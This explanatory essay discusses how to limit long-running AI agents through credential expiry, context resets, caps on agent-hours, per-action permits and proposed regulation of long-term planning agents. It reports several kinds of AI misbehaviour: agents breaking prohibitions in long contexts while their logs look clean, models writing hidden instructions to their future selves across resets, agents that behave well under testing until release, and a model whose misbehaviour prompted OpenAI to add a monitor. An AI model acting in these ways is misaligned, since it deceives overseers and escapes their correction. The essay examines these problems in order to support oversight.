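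*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives an example of how credentials without short expiry times can be misused. Someone who intercepts a travel-booking agent's login credential on public Wi-Fi could use it to change flights or make payments days after the agent has finished.

Expiry times achieve little if the controlling program automatically renews every permission, because the agent then keeps its access for as long as that program runs. An agent could also use an hour's access to create an account that never expires.

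### Resetting the context

A long transcript can make an agent less reliable. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as the context grows, but keep following instructions to take an action. For example, the warehouse agent might break a rule against giving out customers' bank details while still logging every payment as instructed, so an owner who checked only the log would see nothing wrong.

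The paper suggests resetting the context when it reaches a "safe token budget". If a model reliably obeys a prohibition for 20 turns and each turn averages 1,500 tokens, the operator resets the context after 30,000 tokens. Repeating the prohibition every few turns also restores compliance. Training may reduce the need for resets. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training a model to retain them kept it aligned for longer.

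### How short runs add up to a long project

A reset also erases information the agent needs, such as a delivery date it has promised a customer, so operators often let agents keep notes or other records. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that gets quotes for parts, waits two days for a manager's approval and then waits three weeks for delivery. Its software records the result of each step that involves the outside world. If the program crashes, it restarts, rebuilds its state from the record and skips completed steps. The agent would therefore still complete the order even if its owner shut it down every evening.

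Large projects can also continue across different agents and models. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group of agents, then put them into new prompts. They also moved agents from other problems and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning the finished proof into a form a computer could check.

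Handoffs like these make it hard to say what counts as one run, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out. They can also pass on unauthorised instructions. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training wrote such instructions into the summaries that carry a task past a reset. An operator could allow only notes in a fixed form, such as a list of open orders and their due dates, but this would leave less room for useful reasoning as well as for hidden instructions.

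To limit how long the whole project lasts, the operator also has to count any work that continues after the agent's run ends, such as a program the agent scheduled or a job it gave to a contractor.

### Why clock time is a weak measure

Before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
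|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, if all ran throughout | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Time for one agent to run as many hours | 7 months | 100 years |

The Navier–Stokes run took less than twice as long by the clock but used up to 176 times as many agent-hours. The ratio may be lower because OpenAI moved some agents to the problem partway through the effort. OpenAI's count of about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes doesn't depend on how long each agent ran.

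How much work an agent does in an hour also depends on the hardware. The slowest model in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) generates 6.9 tokens per second, or about 25,000 an hour, and a model ten times as fast would generate about 250,000. *AGIBenchmark* therefore bases its time limits on the slowest model, and it counts tokens and model requests separately.

A time limit needs a rule for which time counts. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tests whether agents can build climate models, gives them six hours but stops the clock during some interruptions. It also limits each run to 18 hours of elapsed time. If a rate limit blocks the agent and the error message doesn't give a reset time, the wait counts against the six hours.

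Elapsed time can also overstate an agent's activity. Prakash's purchasing agent takes more than three weeks to complete an order but spends nearly all of that time waiting. The table below compares this order with a project on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run and with an agent that deletes the customer records in its first minute.

| Limit | Three-week order | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Deleting the records |
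|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours for the whole project | Ends it before delivery | Ends it after 24 hours | Allows it |
| 24 hours per agent, with handoffs | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| 1,000 agent-hours of active work | Allows it | Ends it after 6 minutes | Allows it |
| Ten agents at once | Allows it | Stretches it to 10 years | Allows it |
| No permission to delete records | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |
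| Human approval for irreversible actions | Pauses it before payment | Allows it | Blocks it unless a person approves |

A cap on total work or on the number of agents limits large projects without stopping slow, simple ones. A spending cap would have a similar effect. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars". If the total was $5 million, each agent-hour cost about $6, and a budget of $1,000 would have paid for roughly 175 agent-hours.

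Preventing quick damage requires control over individual actions. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a design in which the model has no passwords and can only suggest actions. A separate program issues a permit for each approved action, with an expiry time and a maximum charge for the risk. If circumstances change before the agent uses the permit, the program won't carry out the action without a new assessment. The same rules apply whether the model made its plan in a second or over months. But someone has to estimate the risk of each action, and several actions that look harmless and have low charges may be dangerous together.

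### Splitting work into short, reviewed tasks

Carlsmith argues that AI systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe without long-term goals. They could write papers, run short experiments, find bugs in code or briefly test a system's security. People could judge the results soon afterwards, with help from other AI systems.

Some research may be difficult to divide in this way. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) predicts that language models will need to get better at long tasks before they can automate research, because many important research tasks are long. A stronger objection, which Carlsmith associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that making the world safe may require a large task that only a powerful AI pursuing long-term goals could perform.

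Carlsmith replies that a system can help with a long task without having a long-term goal, as with MONA's approval reward. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but doesn't know how. An AI system that optimises only for its immediate reward could still help, as long as the person can recognise good next steps and reward it for suggesting them.

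This approach fails if people can't recognise good steps, and Carlsmith accepts that some safety work may be too hard to check. Companies might also get better results by training long-horizon systems directly, or someone might turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one. Mathematics suits the approach unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, however long it took to find, while there is no comparable check for something like a business plan.

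Frequent human review would also take a lot of staff time. Checking each agent's work for five minutes every hour during the Navier–Stokes run would have taken people about 73,000 hours, or 37 years for one full-time reviewer. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, but the operator would then have to trust them. Reviewers also need to see the project's history because, as OpenAI warns, each step of a harmful sequence can look acceptable on its own.

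### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, who designed the agent in the sealed room, also co-wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should control the resources needed to build them. The paper also calls for mandatory reporting.

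In an interview with Cohen, the Center for AI Policy gives the paper's definition of a long-term planning agent, which is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition therefore depends on the objective horizon, however long the agent runs. An agent that plans for the next decade meets it even if it runs for only an hour, and one that runs for a decade does not if it only ever considers the next hour.

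Cohen and colleagues don't think safety tests can solve the problem. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until its developers release it, and testing it with a real opportunity to escape human control would be too dangerous. Cohen accepts that a ban would also stop some harmless systems, and thinks better research could reduce the number stopped.

Cohen would decide which agents are capable enough to restrict by listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to train an agent that has them. One rough measure of those resources is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. In the interview, recorded in September 2024, he described language models as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since trained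 models specifically for long-running tasks, and the exemption would be harder to justify for those models.

Osogami shares the concern about long-term planning but thinks training compute is an insufficient measure, because agents can gain much of their planning ability from computation they do while running. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how long the model later runs.

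Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Once there is enough evidence that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T actions. They could ignore actions with negligible outside effects, such as generating a token. They would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

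Collecting enough evidence for this rule would be difficult. An agent with 20 possible actions at each step can take about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, so tests could cover only a tiny share of them. An agent whose harmful plan needs 1,000 actions might behave well in every shorter test. The rule also assumes that each action is safe by itself under normal conditions. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if developers can't ensure this, which would probably rule out coding agents that can run any program they write.

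Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose ceilings on three features of an agent: how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how independently it works, and how persistently it pursues goals despite obstacles. They would measure and adjust these features through the model's internal activations, but haven't yet shown that this works. Regulators could set lower ceilings for riskier uses. But Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents running critical infrastructure might need high persistence to be reliable, so a low ceiling on persistence could create its own risks.

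### Commercial pressure for longer runs

Companies have strong reasons to let agents run for longer. Prakash points to work that needs attention over weeks and often costs too much for people to do, such as guiding new customers through a product or tracking patients' referrals and rescheduling their appointments. OpenAI's *Agents API* lets developers build "durable cloud agents", and the company also runs persistent agents itself. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI systems on goals such as maximising a company's profits over a year. A company that stopped its agents every hour for review might lose business to competitors that didn't, so voluntary limits could be hard to maintain.

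OpenAI chose to monitor one of its long-running models and did not announce a maximum run length. The company had paused internal access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. It later restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what happened.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Replaying known failures gives weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones, but OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the first few weeks after it restored access.
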